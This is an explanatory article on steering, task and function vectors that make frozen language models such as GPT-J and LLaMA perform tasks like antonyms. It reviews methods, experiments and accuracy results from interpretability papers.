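# Steering vectors that make a frozen language model perform a task

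## What does it mean to add a vector to a frozen language model?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher inserts into a language model's internal state while the model runs, to change its output. Researchers call the model frozen because its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, do not change. Early work used such vectors to shift the mood or topic of generated text. In October 2023, *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson) and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues) showed that a vector can also make a model perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, when the prompt contains no instruction or example.

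A researcher might want a model to complete the prompt "big →" with "small". The prompt doesn't indicate that the answer should be an opposite, and the model will rarely give one without help. If the researcher adds the right vector partway through the model's computation, "small" often becomes the top prediction. The meaning of "partway through" depends on how the model gets from the arrow to the next word.

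### From the arrow to the next word

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. This embedding is the starting value of a running vector at each token position, and each of the model's layers adds its output to that vector in turn. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. Its value after a given layer is the hidden state at that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, a hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers.

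Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time, with no view of the others. For the last token of a prompt, Todd and colleagues write the update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of the feed-forward block and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$. GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights that turns up in much of this research, has 28 layers with 16 heads each. Its final state at the arrow is therefore a plain sum: the arrow's embedding, 28 feed-forward outputs and 448 head outputs.

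Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer writes into it stays there for later layers to use unless one of them removes it. In "big →", the state at the arrow initially contains no information about "big", so attention heads have to bring that information in from the previous position. Since the model predicts the next word from the last position only, everything the prediction needs must end up there.

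The last step turns a vector into words. The model normalises the final state $h_L$ and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole step in one line:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

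with LN for the normalisation.

Adding a vector is an operation that the model's layers already perform. In the equation of Todd and colleagues, an injected vector is one more term in the sum, next to the outputs of the heads. Its consequences are harder to follow, because every later layer computes something non-linear from the altered state. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with word embeddings, where a changed vector can be matched directly to a word. A change in a middle layer passes through many transformations before any word comes out, so nobody can confidently predict its effect from the vector alone, and one has to run the model to see it.

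### Prompts with examples, without them, and with the wrong ones

There is an ordinary way to get "small" out of the model, which is to show it what is wanted:

"hot → cold, fast → slow, tall → short, big →"

A capable model continues with "small". This is in-context learning (ICL), in which the model performs a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. The prompt never states the rule, so by the final arrow the model's computation must depend on the fact that the paired words are opposites. Researchers hope that this dependence passes through a vector they can copy and use elsewhere.

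To test whether a copied vector has any effect, researchers need prompts on which the model would otherwise fail. The simplest is the zero-shot prompt, which is just "big →" with no examples. The other common choice is the shuffled-label prompt, which keeps the format and words of the examples but mixes up their answers, so the pairs no longer show the task. An example is "hot → short, fast → cold, tall → slow, big →".

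Todd and colleagues measured both on six tasks: giving antonyms, capitalising a word, naming a country's capital, translating from English to French, and forming past tenses and plurals. GPT-J averaged 5.5% correct with zero-shot prompts and 39.1% with shuffled labels. Llama 2 70B, which is more than ten times as large, averaged 8.2% and 52.3%. Todd and colleagues counted only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples, so the maximum possible score is 100% for both models.

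A steering result is hard to interpret without knowing which prompt the vector was added to. Shuffled examples contain wrong answers but still carry information about the task. A list of countries, each followed by another country's capital, still shows that a capital city comes next, and Todd and colleagues acknowledge earlier work in which models guessed some tasks from incorrect labels. A steered accuracy of 40% would therefore be a large gain over GPT-J's accuracy on zero-shot prompts but almost no gain over its accuracy on shuffled ones.

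### Four choices in an injection

An injection inserts a vector into the model's hidden state during a run. The researcher runs the early layers on the prompt "big →", changes the hidden state at a chosen point, and runs the remaining layers from the changed state. The researcher chooses the vector, the layer, the token position, and whether to add the vector to the existing hidden state or replace that state with it.

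The vector can come from a run on a prompt with examples, an average over many such runs, the difference between two averages, or an optimisation procedure that searches for numbers with the desired effect. The layer where it is added varies between studies. Todd and colleagues mostly add theirs about a third of the way up, which is layer 9 in GPT-J, while *Steering Awareness* (2025), which deals with concepts and not tasks, adds its vectors about two-thirds of the way up. Experiments on tasks usually add the vector at the last token, here the arrow, because the prediction comes from there. Work on a model's general behaviour often adds it at more positions. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues add theirs at every position after the user's prompt.

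The fourth choice is between two formulas. Adding gives

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

and replacing gives $h' = v$. Suppose, absurdly, that a hidden state had only two numbers, that the state at the arrow was (2, 1), and that the vector was (0, 3). Adding it with α = 0.5 gives (2, 2.5). Replacing gives (0, 3). If the first number stood for what the model had gathered about "big", it would survive the addition and vanish in the replacement.

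Replacement can still work because it changes only the state at the arrow's position. The state at the position of "big" is intact, so attention heads in later layers can still retrieve the word from there. Hendel and colleagues, who use replacement, note that the arrow could be any token, because the injection overwrites its state.

The factor α sets the strength of the vector. A value of 0 has no effect, 1 adds the vector at the size the researcher measured, and a negative value reverses its direction. Finding a good value takes trial and error. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022) gives an example in which the review sentence "the taste is excellent!" is steered towards negative sentiment. At strengths of 0.5 and 1, the sentence came back unchanged. At 1.5 it became broken, repetitive text about bitter taste, and at 2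 it became "the taste is unpleasant."

Values of α from different papers can't be compared directly, because the size of the added vector depends on both α and the original vector's length. *Steering Awareness* doesn't normalize its vectors, so the same α adds more when the vector is longer. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tries values of α from 0.5 to 5 and reports the best accuracy across all values and layers. This fairly tests whether a vector can work at all, but someone who picks one α and layer in advance should expect lower accuracy.

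### Why intervene at all?

An easier way to look for a task inside a model is to record hidden states from many antonym prompts and many translation prompts, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. The probe will probably succeed, but that would only show a correlation. The translation prompts are full of French words, so the states would differ even if nothing in the model used the difference to choose an answer.

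An injection changes one thing and holds the rest still. The prompt and the weights are the same in both runs, so any difference in the output comes from the inserted vector. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, give the standard definition of such an effect:

$$\text{IE}(m; a) = m(x \mid do(a = a')) - m(x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $m$ is the quantity measured, and $do(a = a')$ means the experimenter sets the internal component $a$ to a new value $a'$. If the probability of "small" after "big →" is 0.01 in the normal run and 0.40 with the injection, the effect is 0.39.

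The experiment shows that adding the vector is enough to cause the change on that prompt, but not whether the model uses the same pathway when it works from real examples. An intervention can succeed through a pathway the model does not normally use. Nadaf cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which steering acted through pathways disconnected from where the information seemed to be located.

### Where the idea came from

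Activation steering grew out of arithmetic on word embeddings. In the early 2010s, researchers found that for some analogies, adding the difference between two related words' embeddings to a third word's embedding gave a vector close to that of the word that completed the analogy. Activation steering applies the same kind of arithmetic to activations in the middle of the network.

Subramani and colleagues used the name "steering vectors" in 2022 for vectors they added to a frozen GPT-2, the smallest version, with 117 million weights. For each target sentence, they started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent to maximize the probability the model gave that sentence. Adding the vector in the middle of the 12-layer stack recovered the sentences almost word for word, with scores at or near 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a target text on a scale that runs to 100.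 The score was 34 at the embedding layer and 7 just before the output matrix. Each vector produced only one sentence, and each new sentence required a new search. They also made a more general vector by subtracting the average vector for positive reviews from the average for negative ones. Adding it changed "excellent" to "unpleasant".

In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) produced steering vectors without the search. They ran GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the scaled difference to the activations during a new run. The model then continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of disgust. When they added a vector made from the word "weddings" at the best layer, more than 90% of 200 completions of a neutral prompt contained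 a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without the vector.

The two papers of October 2023 extracted vectors from prompts with worked examples and used them to make the model perform a task. A month later, Liu and colleagues proposed in-context vectors. In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) explain that this method computes a vector from the differences in activations between contrasting examples of a behaviour, then adds it to every layer at an adjustable strength.

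### A task is not a tone

Tone is a matter of degree, and a vector can do much to make a model sound more loving by making a whole family of words more likely. Producing antonyms is different because the model has to follow a rule that maps inputs to outputs. The same vector has to produce "small" after "big" and "cold" after "hot", and the first word of the answer is either right or wrong.

Todd and colleagues use antonyms to rule out the idea that steering is simple word arithmetic. Suppose the vector v were a fixed offset between word embeddings, so that big + v = small. The relation runs both ways, so small + v = big as well. Substituting the first equation into the second gives big + 2v = big, which forces v to be zero. One constant vector can serve both directions only if the layers after it contribute a computation whose result depends on the word in the prompt.

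Brumley and colleagues tested both demands on a 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Todd and colleagues' vectors did better on all the word tasks, including antonyms. Liu's in-context vectors did better at cleaning up toxic sentences and at turning negative sentiment positive, where Todd's pushed the wrong way. The comparison covers only one model and a handful of tasks, but it is reason enough not to assume that success at one kind of steering carries over to the other.

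The vocabulary is a mess, unfortunately. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, coined "task vector" for a difference between weights. They fine-tune a model on a task, meaning that they train it further, and subtract the old weights from the new:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

Adding λτ to a model's weights moves the model towards the task, and subtracting it moves the model away. Subtracting a vector obtained from toxic comments cut the share of toxic text from GPT-2 Large from 4.8% to 0.8%. Such a vector has as many entries as the model has weights, requires training to make, and changes the model for every later input. A vector added to the hidden state has a few thousand entries and has no effect after the run ends.

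Hendel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they borrowed the term "task vector". Their task vector is a whole hidden state, taken from a prompt with examples, that replaces the hidden state of a new prompt. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025), for instance, still uses the older sense. The meaning of "function vector" has also changed. Todd and colleagues use it for a sum of average outputs from selected attention heads, while Nadaf uses it for the average hidden state with examples minus the average without. Nadaf's version is better called a mean-difference vector.

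## How can a task be captured from a single hidden state?

Hendel and colleagues take their task vector from a single run of the model by copying the hidden state at the last arrow token of a prompt with examples. Copying the state is easier than showing that it holds the task, because it might hold only the answer to the query in that prompt. Most of their procedure is designed to rule out that possibility.

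Their hypothesis draws on statistical learning theory, in which a learning algorithm turns a set of training examples into a parameter θ, which specifies one function from a family. For example, training a linear classifier produces a list of coefficients, and the classifier then needs only those coefficients and the new input. A nearest-neighbour method instead keeps all its training examples and compares every new input with them.

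A transformer could in principle treat the examples in its prompt either way. Write S for the examples, x for the query and T for the model, so that ordinary in-context learning is T([S, x]). Hendel and colleagues propose that this splits into two parts:

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta(S))$$

The layers up to some layer L compress the examples S into a vector θ(S), and the later layers apply that vector to the query x. This requires that θ(S) not depend on x, and that the later layers depend on S only through θ(S). The architecture guarantees neither condition, because attention heads in every layer can attend to both the examples and the query.

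### The dummy query

Suppose the task is to name the colour of a food, and the query is corn. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →". Plum is a dummy query, and nobody needs its answer.
2. Save the hidden state at the last arrow after layer L. This is θ.
3. Start a new run on "Corn →", with no examples.
4. After layer L, replace the arrow's hidden state with θ and let the remaining layers finish.

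If the hypothesis is right, the model should now predict "Yellow".

The dummy query keeps the answer to the real query out of θ. The early layers can attend to the query as well as to the examples, so if the first prompt had ended in "Corn →", the saved state might already have contained "yellow". Injecting that state would then have copied the answer instead of conveying the task. With plum as the dummy query, a leaked answer would be "purple", which counts as an error for corn. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query while the model computed θ, but this led to poor performance.

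Running "Corn →" on its own gives f no direct access to the examples. An attention head in a late layer can't attend to "Lime → Green" and copy its pattern, because those words aren't in the prompt, so any information the late layers get from the examples has to come through θ.

Hendel and colleagues choose the layer L by trying each layer on a separate set of development queries and keeping the best one, which lies somewhere in the middle of the model.

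### How much of the ability survives

The experiments cover 18 tasks: six algorithmic ones on letters and lists, four translation tasks, four linguistic ones such as plurals and antonyms, and four that need factual knowledge, such as naming a country's capital. Every answer is a single token. Hendel and colleagues ran them on seven open models: LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, GPT-J, and Pythia with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion.

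Injecting the vector preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy that each model reached with examples in its prompt. With neither examples nor a vector, the models answered 10–20% of queries correctly. Averaging the 18 published scores for LLaMA 13B gives an accuracy of 15% with neither, 79% with the vector and 87% with the examples.

The averages hide a good deal of variation. These are some of the scores for LLaMA 7B:

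| Task | Bare query | With task vector | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Antonyms | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Next letter | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Previous letter | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| To uppercase | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| First item of a list | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

On several tasks, the vector does as well as the examples or slightly better. Where it does badly, the model may just be bad at the task, as with naming the previous letter. But on converting to uppercase, the model never fails with examples and fails four times in ten with the vector. The drop is larger when Pythia 2.8B translates from English to Spanish, where accuracy falls from 0.76 with examples to 0.26 with the vector.

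*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) applies a stricter test, counting a task vector as successfully formed only if its accuracy is close to the full prompt's and higher than the bare query's. Vectors for capitals and antonyms easily meet both conditions. In LLaMA 7B, the uppercase vector beats the bare query but does not come close to the full prompt. For "first item of a list", a vector has almost no room to improve on the bare query.

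Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the basic result in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. They made each vector from ten examples and injected it into Llama-13B, which raised average accuracy from 10% to 72%. Their tasks included a deliberately hard group, so the average isn't directly comparable with Hendel's. With two examples in the prompt and no vector, the model reached 73%, so a vector made from ten examples raised average accuracy about as much as two examples in the prompt.

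### Do the vectors group by task?

If θ represents the task, it should change little when the examples or the dummy query change. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, using different examples and dummy queries. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which projects high-dimensional points into two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. Each task formed its own cluster, and tasks of the same category lay near one another. t-SNE can make clusters look cleaner than they are, so the distances between the original vectors are better evidence. Those distances were also smaller within a task than between tasks.

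The clusters still show only a correlation, and they have the same weakness as a probe. Prompts for one task share vocabulary, which alone could make their vectors similar.

In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025) reduce this worry by using models that accept both text and images. They specified the same task with written examples or with pictures, and the vectors grouped by task rather than by medium. The prompts still shared some vocabulary, because the answers were words in both cases. They got stronger evidence by injecting a vector from written examples into Idefics2 while the model processed a picture, with no other hint of the task. Accuracy over six tasks averaged 51%, compared with 1% for the picture alone and 18% when the written examples preceded the picture in the prompt.

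### When the vector contradicts the examples

In Hendel's main experiment, the model answers without the examples in its prompt, whereas in ordinary in-context learning the last arrow can attend to them in every layer. To test whether the examples or the vector has more influence, Hendel and colleagues made them conflict. A prompt such as "a → b, f → g, m →" shows the next-letter task, and its correct continuation is "n". They left the examples in place and replaced the last arrow's state with a vector for the uppercase task, which calls for "M".

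The model mostly performed the vector's task instead of the one shown in the examples. Without an injection, it gave the next letter 92% of the time, but with the uppercase vector it gave the capital letter 77% of the time. When the examples showed the last item of a list and the vector was for the first item, it scored 0.78 on the vector's task. When the examples showed past tenses and the vector was for gerunds ("go → going"), it scored 0.95.

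The list result is weaker than it looks, because the three LLaMA models give the first item for 77% to 96% of bare list queries, even without a vector. The injection may only have erased the "last item" task from the arrow's state, leaving the model to give the first item by default. The other two pairs don't have this problem, because bare queries produced no capital letters or gerunds in any of the seven models.

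So the vector can override the examples in the prompt, at least for these pairs. Replacing the arrow's state removes whatever information it held about next letters up to layer L, and the result shows that later layers seldom rebuild the old task from the prompt. Those layers might still draw on the examples more in a normal run, when the state is intact. The published scores also count only answers to the injected task, so they don't show whether the remaining 23% in the uppercase test were next letters or something else.

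Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) studied the normal run more directly, without inserting a vector, in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*. They gave models a prompt with translation examples and cut off all attention to those examples from a chosen layer onwards. Translation failed when the cut began in an early layer. In LLaMA 7B, cutting from around layers 13–15 of 32 did little harm, although translation into French needed the examples for a few more layers. The outputs were whole sentences, which extends the finding beyond one-token answers.

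Sia and colleagues then cut attention to the whole input, including the sentence to translate. LLaMA and GPT-Neo, another open model, never regained their normal quality, no matter how late the cut came. f(x; θ) would predict this, since the late layers still need x after they stop needing S. But their experiment leaves the hidden states of the whole source sentence untouched, and any of those could carry task information. It supports the claim that the model eventually stops needing the examples, but provides little evidence about whether one vector holds what they contributed.

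Researchers can test the separation more cleanly in a tiny model trained for the purpose. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses small transformers that predict the next state in a sequence, where the "task" is the table of probabilities for moving from one state to another. The experiment replaces an attention layer's output with the output from a sequence that follows a different table. In one such model, the results indicated that the later components identify the table from this output alone. This suggests that a transformer can work as Hendel describes, though a network trained on one narrow family of problems may well be more neatly organised than LLaMA.

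### Subtracting what the prompts have in common

A whole hidden state reflects the arrow, the layout of the prompt and the dummy query as well as the task. In the models that Luo and colleagues studied, vectors for mismatched tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.58, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Much of each vector is therefore common to all the tasks.

The vector's common part does little harm when the vector replaces a state, because the replaced state contained it too. If a researcher adds the vector instead, the state ends up with the common part twice. Kharlapenko and colleagues describe the usual practice as averaging the hidden state at the arrow token over many prompts for one task. This reduces the influence of individual examples and queries but keeps everything the prompts share, including the common part.

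The mean-difference recipe removes the common part by subtraction. In the form that Nadaf uses, it is

$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell^{\text{with examples}}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell^{\text{without examples}}]$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at the final token after layer $\ell$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a set of prompts. Nadaf takes 15 inputs of each kind and adds the result, multiplied by a strength α, to the final token of a new prompt.

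Imagine a model whose hidden states have three numbers. All the values here are invented.

| Query | State with antonym examples | State without examples |
|---|---|---|
| hot → | (8, 2, 3) | (7, 2, 1) |
| tall → | (8, −1, 4) | (7, −1, −1) |
| wet → | (8, −1, 2) | (7, −1, 0) |
| Average | (8, 0, 3) | (7, 0, 0) |

The difference between the averages is

$$v = (8, 0, 3) - (7, 0, 0) = (1, 0, 3)$$

The first number is large in every state and mostly cancels. The second depends on the query word and drops out. The third rises when the prompt contains antonym examples and remains.

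Suppose the state at the arrow in "big →" is (7, 1, 0). Adding v with α = 1 gives (8, 1, 3), which keeps the 1 that belongs to "big".

Subtraction also changes which tasks look alike. If translation examples give an average of (8, 0, −3), the whole states for translation and antonyms, which is (8, 0, 3), have a cosine similarity of 0.75. Subtracting (7, 0, 0) from both lowers the similarity to −0.8, so the resulting vectors are nearly opposite.

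In the toy example, the first entry of v is still 1. This could be the effect of having any examples in the prompt, whatever their task. To remove that effect, it would be better to subtract the hidden state of a shuffled-label prompt, which also contains examples, but this would also remove any information about the task that remains in the shuffled examples.

The wording of the prompts without examples also matters. Even without examples, Nadaf's prompts specify the task, as in "The opposite of big is" or "antonym(big) =", so his vector contains what the examples add to that wording. If the templates used a bare arrow instead, the same formula would give a vector for everything that distinguishes an antonym prompt from a lone word.

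*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) computes both a mean-difference vector and Hendel's task vector for a problem in which a model tracks a walk through a graph, and finds them nearly perpendicular. They may differ partly because the mean-difference vector comes from tokens along the walk, while the task vector comes from the line break just before the answer. The problem is also unlike the word tasks considered so far. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a finding about one kind of vector applies to the other.

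### Limits that Hendel and colleagues state

They acknowledge that their tasks are simple and that arithmetic reasoning, for example, might need more than one vector. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, found that one vector can fail on simpler tasks too. They confirmed that a vector works in LLaMA-7B for countries and capitals, a task that one example can convey. They then tried rules that only become clear over several examples, such as answering 1 for strings longer than five characters and 0 for the rest. With the vector, the model's accuracy on these stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

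The restriction to one-token answers is harder to judge. An injection changes one state, and after the first token the model continues from its own output. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, applied the replacement method to 3,096 varied tasks in Llama-3-8B and found that it worked well for only a small share of them. It worked for translating a full sentence into French, where the first French words probably help keep the rest in French. It failed when the answer had to be a structured record of a car's colour, city and model. A single vector at the arrow barely changed the probabilities of the correct tokens.

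Hendel and colleagues also don't explain how the model builds θ from the examples or how the later layers use it, so their results fit more than one mechanism. Dong and colleagues, for instance, conjecture that the injected vector acts as a single example blended from the real ones. If so, it needn't contain an abstract rule. Todd and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry the task to the last token and built their vector from those.

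## How is a function vector built from attention heads?

Much of the hidden state at the last arrow has little to do with the task, so Todd and colleagues wanted to isolate the few outputs that encode the task. They considered only attention heads, because a feed-forward block can't move information from earlier examples such as "hot → cold" to the last arrow.

A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads over prompts for one task. Averaging and adding are easy, so most of the method consists of choosing the heads.

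### Testing one head at a time

Todd and colleagues begin by recording what each head does when the examples are correct. For each task they run the model on 100 prompts with ten examples each, keeping to prompts that the model answers correctly, and save every head's output at the last token. The average for head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on task $t$ is

$$\bar{a}^t_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

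where $P_t$ is the set of prompts. The examples and queries vary from prompt to prompt, so the average should lose most of what is specific to "hot" or "big" and keep what antonym prompts have in common. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) skips this average and makes a separate function vector from each prompt, in order to study how a single prompt forms one.

Next come the shuffled-label prompts, 25 for each task. Suppose the prompt is "hot → short, fast → cold, tall → slow, big →". The researchers note the probability of "small", then run the same prompt again with one change. At the last token, they replace one head's output with its average from the correct antonym prompts. This is activation patching, which means replacing one activation with its value from another run and measuring how the output changes. The rise or fall in the probability of the right answer is the head's causal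 indirect effect (CIE) on that prompt:

$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^t_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ is the right answer, and $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the probability that the model gives it.

Shuffled prompts are a stricter test than bare queries would be, because they already contain a list of word pairs, so a head that conveys only that format adds little.

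Averaging a head's CIE over the shuffled prompts for each task, and then over tasks, gives its average indirect effect (AIE):

$$\text{AIE}(\ell, j) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{p}}\left[\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p})\right]\right]$$

For GPT-J the outer average covers 18 tasks. With 448 heads and 25 prompts per task, that comes to 201,600 patched runs.

The table below works through two heads, two tasks and two prompts per task. All the probabilities are invented.

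| Query and right answer | Shuffled prompt | With head A's average | With head B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| big → small | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| wet → dry | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Peru → Lima | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Kenya → Nairobi | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Head A raises the probability of the right antonym by 0.06 and 0.02, an average of 0.04. On capitals it adds 0.09 and 0.03, an average of 0.06. Its AIE is the average across the two tasks, 0.05. Head B averages 0 on antonyms and 0.01 on capitals, so its AIE is 0.005. Only head A would be on the list.

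Real effects are about this small. The strongest head in GPT-J has an AIE of roughly 0.053, and the strongest in Llama 2 70B about 0.037, so no single head restores the task. Todd and colleagues take the heads with the highest AIE as a set $\mathcal{A}$ and add up their averages:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^t_{\ell j}$$

Every task uses the same list of heads, but each head's average differs between tasks. Head A would contribute its antonym average to the antonym vector and its capitals average to the capitals vector.

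Todd and colleagues put ten heads on the list for GPT-J because accuracy levelled off at around ten for most of the 18 tasks, though a few kept improving with more. They lengthened the list for larger models, to 20 heads in Llama 2 7B, 50 in Llama 2 13B and 100 in Llama 2 70B, which is 2% or 3% of each model's heads.

### What the vector achieves

Todd and colleagues write their prompts as questions and answers, with "Q:" before the query and "A:" on the next line, so they add the vector at the final colon instead of an arrow. They add it at full size, about a third of the way up the model. An answer counts as correct if its first token is the model's top prediction. These are the average accuracies on their six main tasks, including results for GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion weights:

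| Model | Heads | Layer | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with vector | Shuffled | Shuffled with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 10 | 9 | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 50 | 15 | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 | 26 | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B.

In GPT-J, the vector raises accuracy by about 52 percentage points on both kinds of prompt, to 57.5% with no examples and 90.8% with ten examples that have wrong answers. These examples evidently still help a lot, and the vector alone does not fully replace them. Llama 2 70B depends on them much less.

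The GPT-J average also combines tasks with very different scores. In another experiment from the same paper, zero-shot scores ranged from 19.7% for past tenses to 83.2% for capitals.

Todd and colleagues tested only queries that GPT-J answered correctly when given ten correct examples, so 57.5% is the share of those queries that it also answers correctly with the vector, not the share of all queries. They repeated the layer-by-layer zero-shot test on GPT-J without this filter and found little difference, with slight drops on a few tasks. Without the filter, the ceiling for the vector's score is the model's accuracy with ten examples instead of 100%. If that accuracy is 60%, for example, a vector that scores 50% is close to the ceiling.

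### Why a plain average of the hidden state does so badly

Before testing any heads, Todd and colleagues averaged the whole hidden state at the last token over a set of antonym prompts and added this layer average to the hidden state of a bare query. When they did this at layer 12 of GPT-J, the model gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. This suggested that the hidden state encoded the task and led them to look for a better vector. But in the six-task comparison, the layer average reached only 9.5% zero-shot accuracy, four points above no intervention.

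This is puzzling because Hendel and colleagues also used a whole hidden state, taken from a single prompt, and kept 80–90% of the accuracy that examples give. The layer average must contain some information about the task, because it raised GPT-J's accuracy on shuffled-label prompts from 39.1% to 79.5%.

The choice of layer explains some of the difference. Todd's comparison used a fixed layer about a third of the way through the model, whereas Hendel and colleagues searched for the best layer. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) ran the zero-shot test on the same six tasks in GPT-J and got 29.2% from the plain average at layer 15.

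The difference between adding and replacing probably explains much of the rest. Jorgensen and colleagues model a hidden state as

$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i$$

where $f$ is the behaviour of interest, $b$ is an offset that all hidden states share, and $v_i$ is whatever is peculiar to one prompt. Averaging many states removes the $v_i$ but leaves $b$, which addition then doubles.

The invented three-number model from the mean-difference example shows why this could matter. Its state at "big →" was (7, 1, 0) and its average over antonym prompts was (8, 0, 3), with the third number marking the task. Adding gives (15, 1, 3), and replacing gives (8, 0, 3). Each layer normalises the state before using it, simplified here to dividing the vector by its length. The task number is then 0.20 in the sum but 0.35 in the replacement, because adding roughly doubles the offset in the first number and so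 makes the vector longer.

Replacing the state may have another advantage over adding a vector. GPT-J tends to repeat a lone word, answering "December" when the query is "December". Replacing the state removes whatever the early layers have contributed to that answer, at least at that position, whereas an added vector has to outweigh it.

Jorgensen and colleagues tested the offset's effect directly by estimating $b$ from general text and subtracting it from the average. At layer 15, this raised accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from capitals and French translation, while the other four tasks improved only slightly. The subtraction did not help at every layer, and the size of a layer's offset did not predict whether subtracting it would help, so the offset can't be the full explanation.

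Differences in tasks and models are less likely to be the cause, because both groups tested GPT-J and included antonyms, capitals, plurals and translation. Todd's filter doesn't account for the low score either, since it removes the hardest queries. But none of these papers compares adding with replacing while holding the layer, prompts and tasks fixed, so the size of each contribution is unknown.

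The advantage of choosing heads depends on which average it is compared with. In Todd's table, choosing heads beats averaging the state by 48 points, but the lead shrinks to about 12 against a centred average at a better layer. The second figure is rough because Jorgensen chose a layer by testing all of them, while Todd used a rule of thumb.

### Faster ways to choose the heads

Patching is slow because it requires a separate run for every head on every prompt. It also needs correct answers to score against. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes this requirement as a drawback of function vectors. In its experiments, function vectors use 32 labelled examples to choose heads or layers.

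*Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (Pham, Segeler and colleagues, 2026) replaces patching with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method runs the model forward once, then makes one backward pass that divides the right answer's score, layer by layer, among the components that contributed to it. These two passes give a value for every head.

Their prompts contain an instruction instead of examples, such as "Find the antonym" followed by the query. They mark by hand the words without which the task would be undefined, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". A head's score is

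$$\rho^h = \sum_{j \in J} \max\left(R(A^h_{S,j} \mid y),\, 0\right)$$

where $J$ is the set of marked tokens, $A^h_{S,j}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from the last token $S$ to token $j$, and $R$ is the relevance of that attention to the right answer $y$. A head scores highly if the answer depends on its attention to the words that define the task.

Pham and colleagues compared relevance propagation with AIE on three chat models with 3 to 8 billion weights, using 20 heads each time. Relevance propagation was about 500 times faster, and the heads it chose gave average accuracy up to 19.4 percentage points higher. For capitalisation and translation in the smallest model, only the heads chosen by relevance propagation gave meaningful results.

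This advantage holds when one list of heads has to serve all the tasks. When Pham and colleagues chose a separate list for each task, patching did about as well, though it is still slower. Patching's weaker results with a single list may therefore come more from averaging over dozens of unrelated tasks than from patching itself, because averaging favours heads that help a little on every task over heads that matter a lot for translation.

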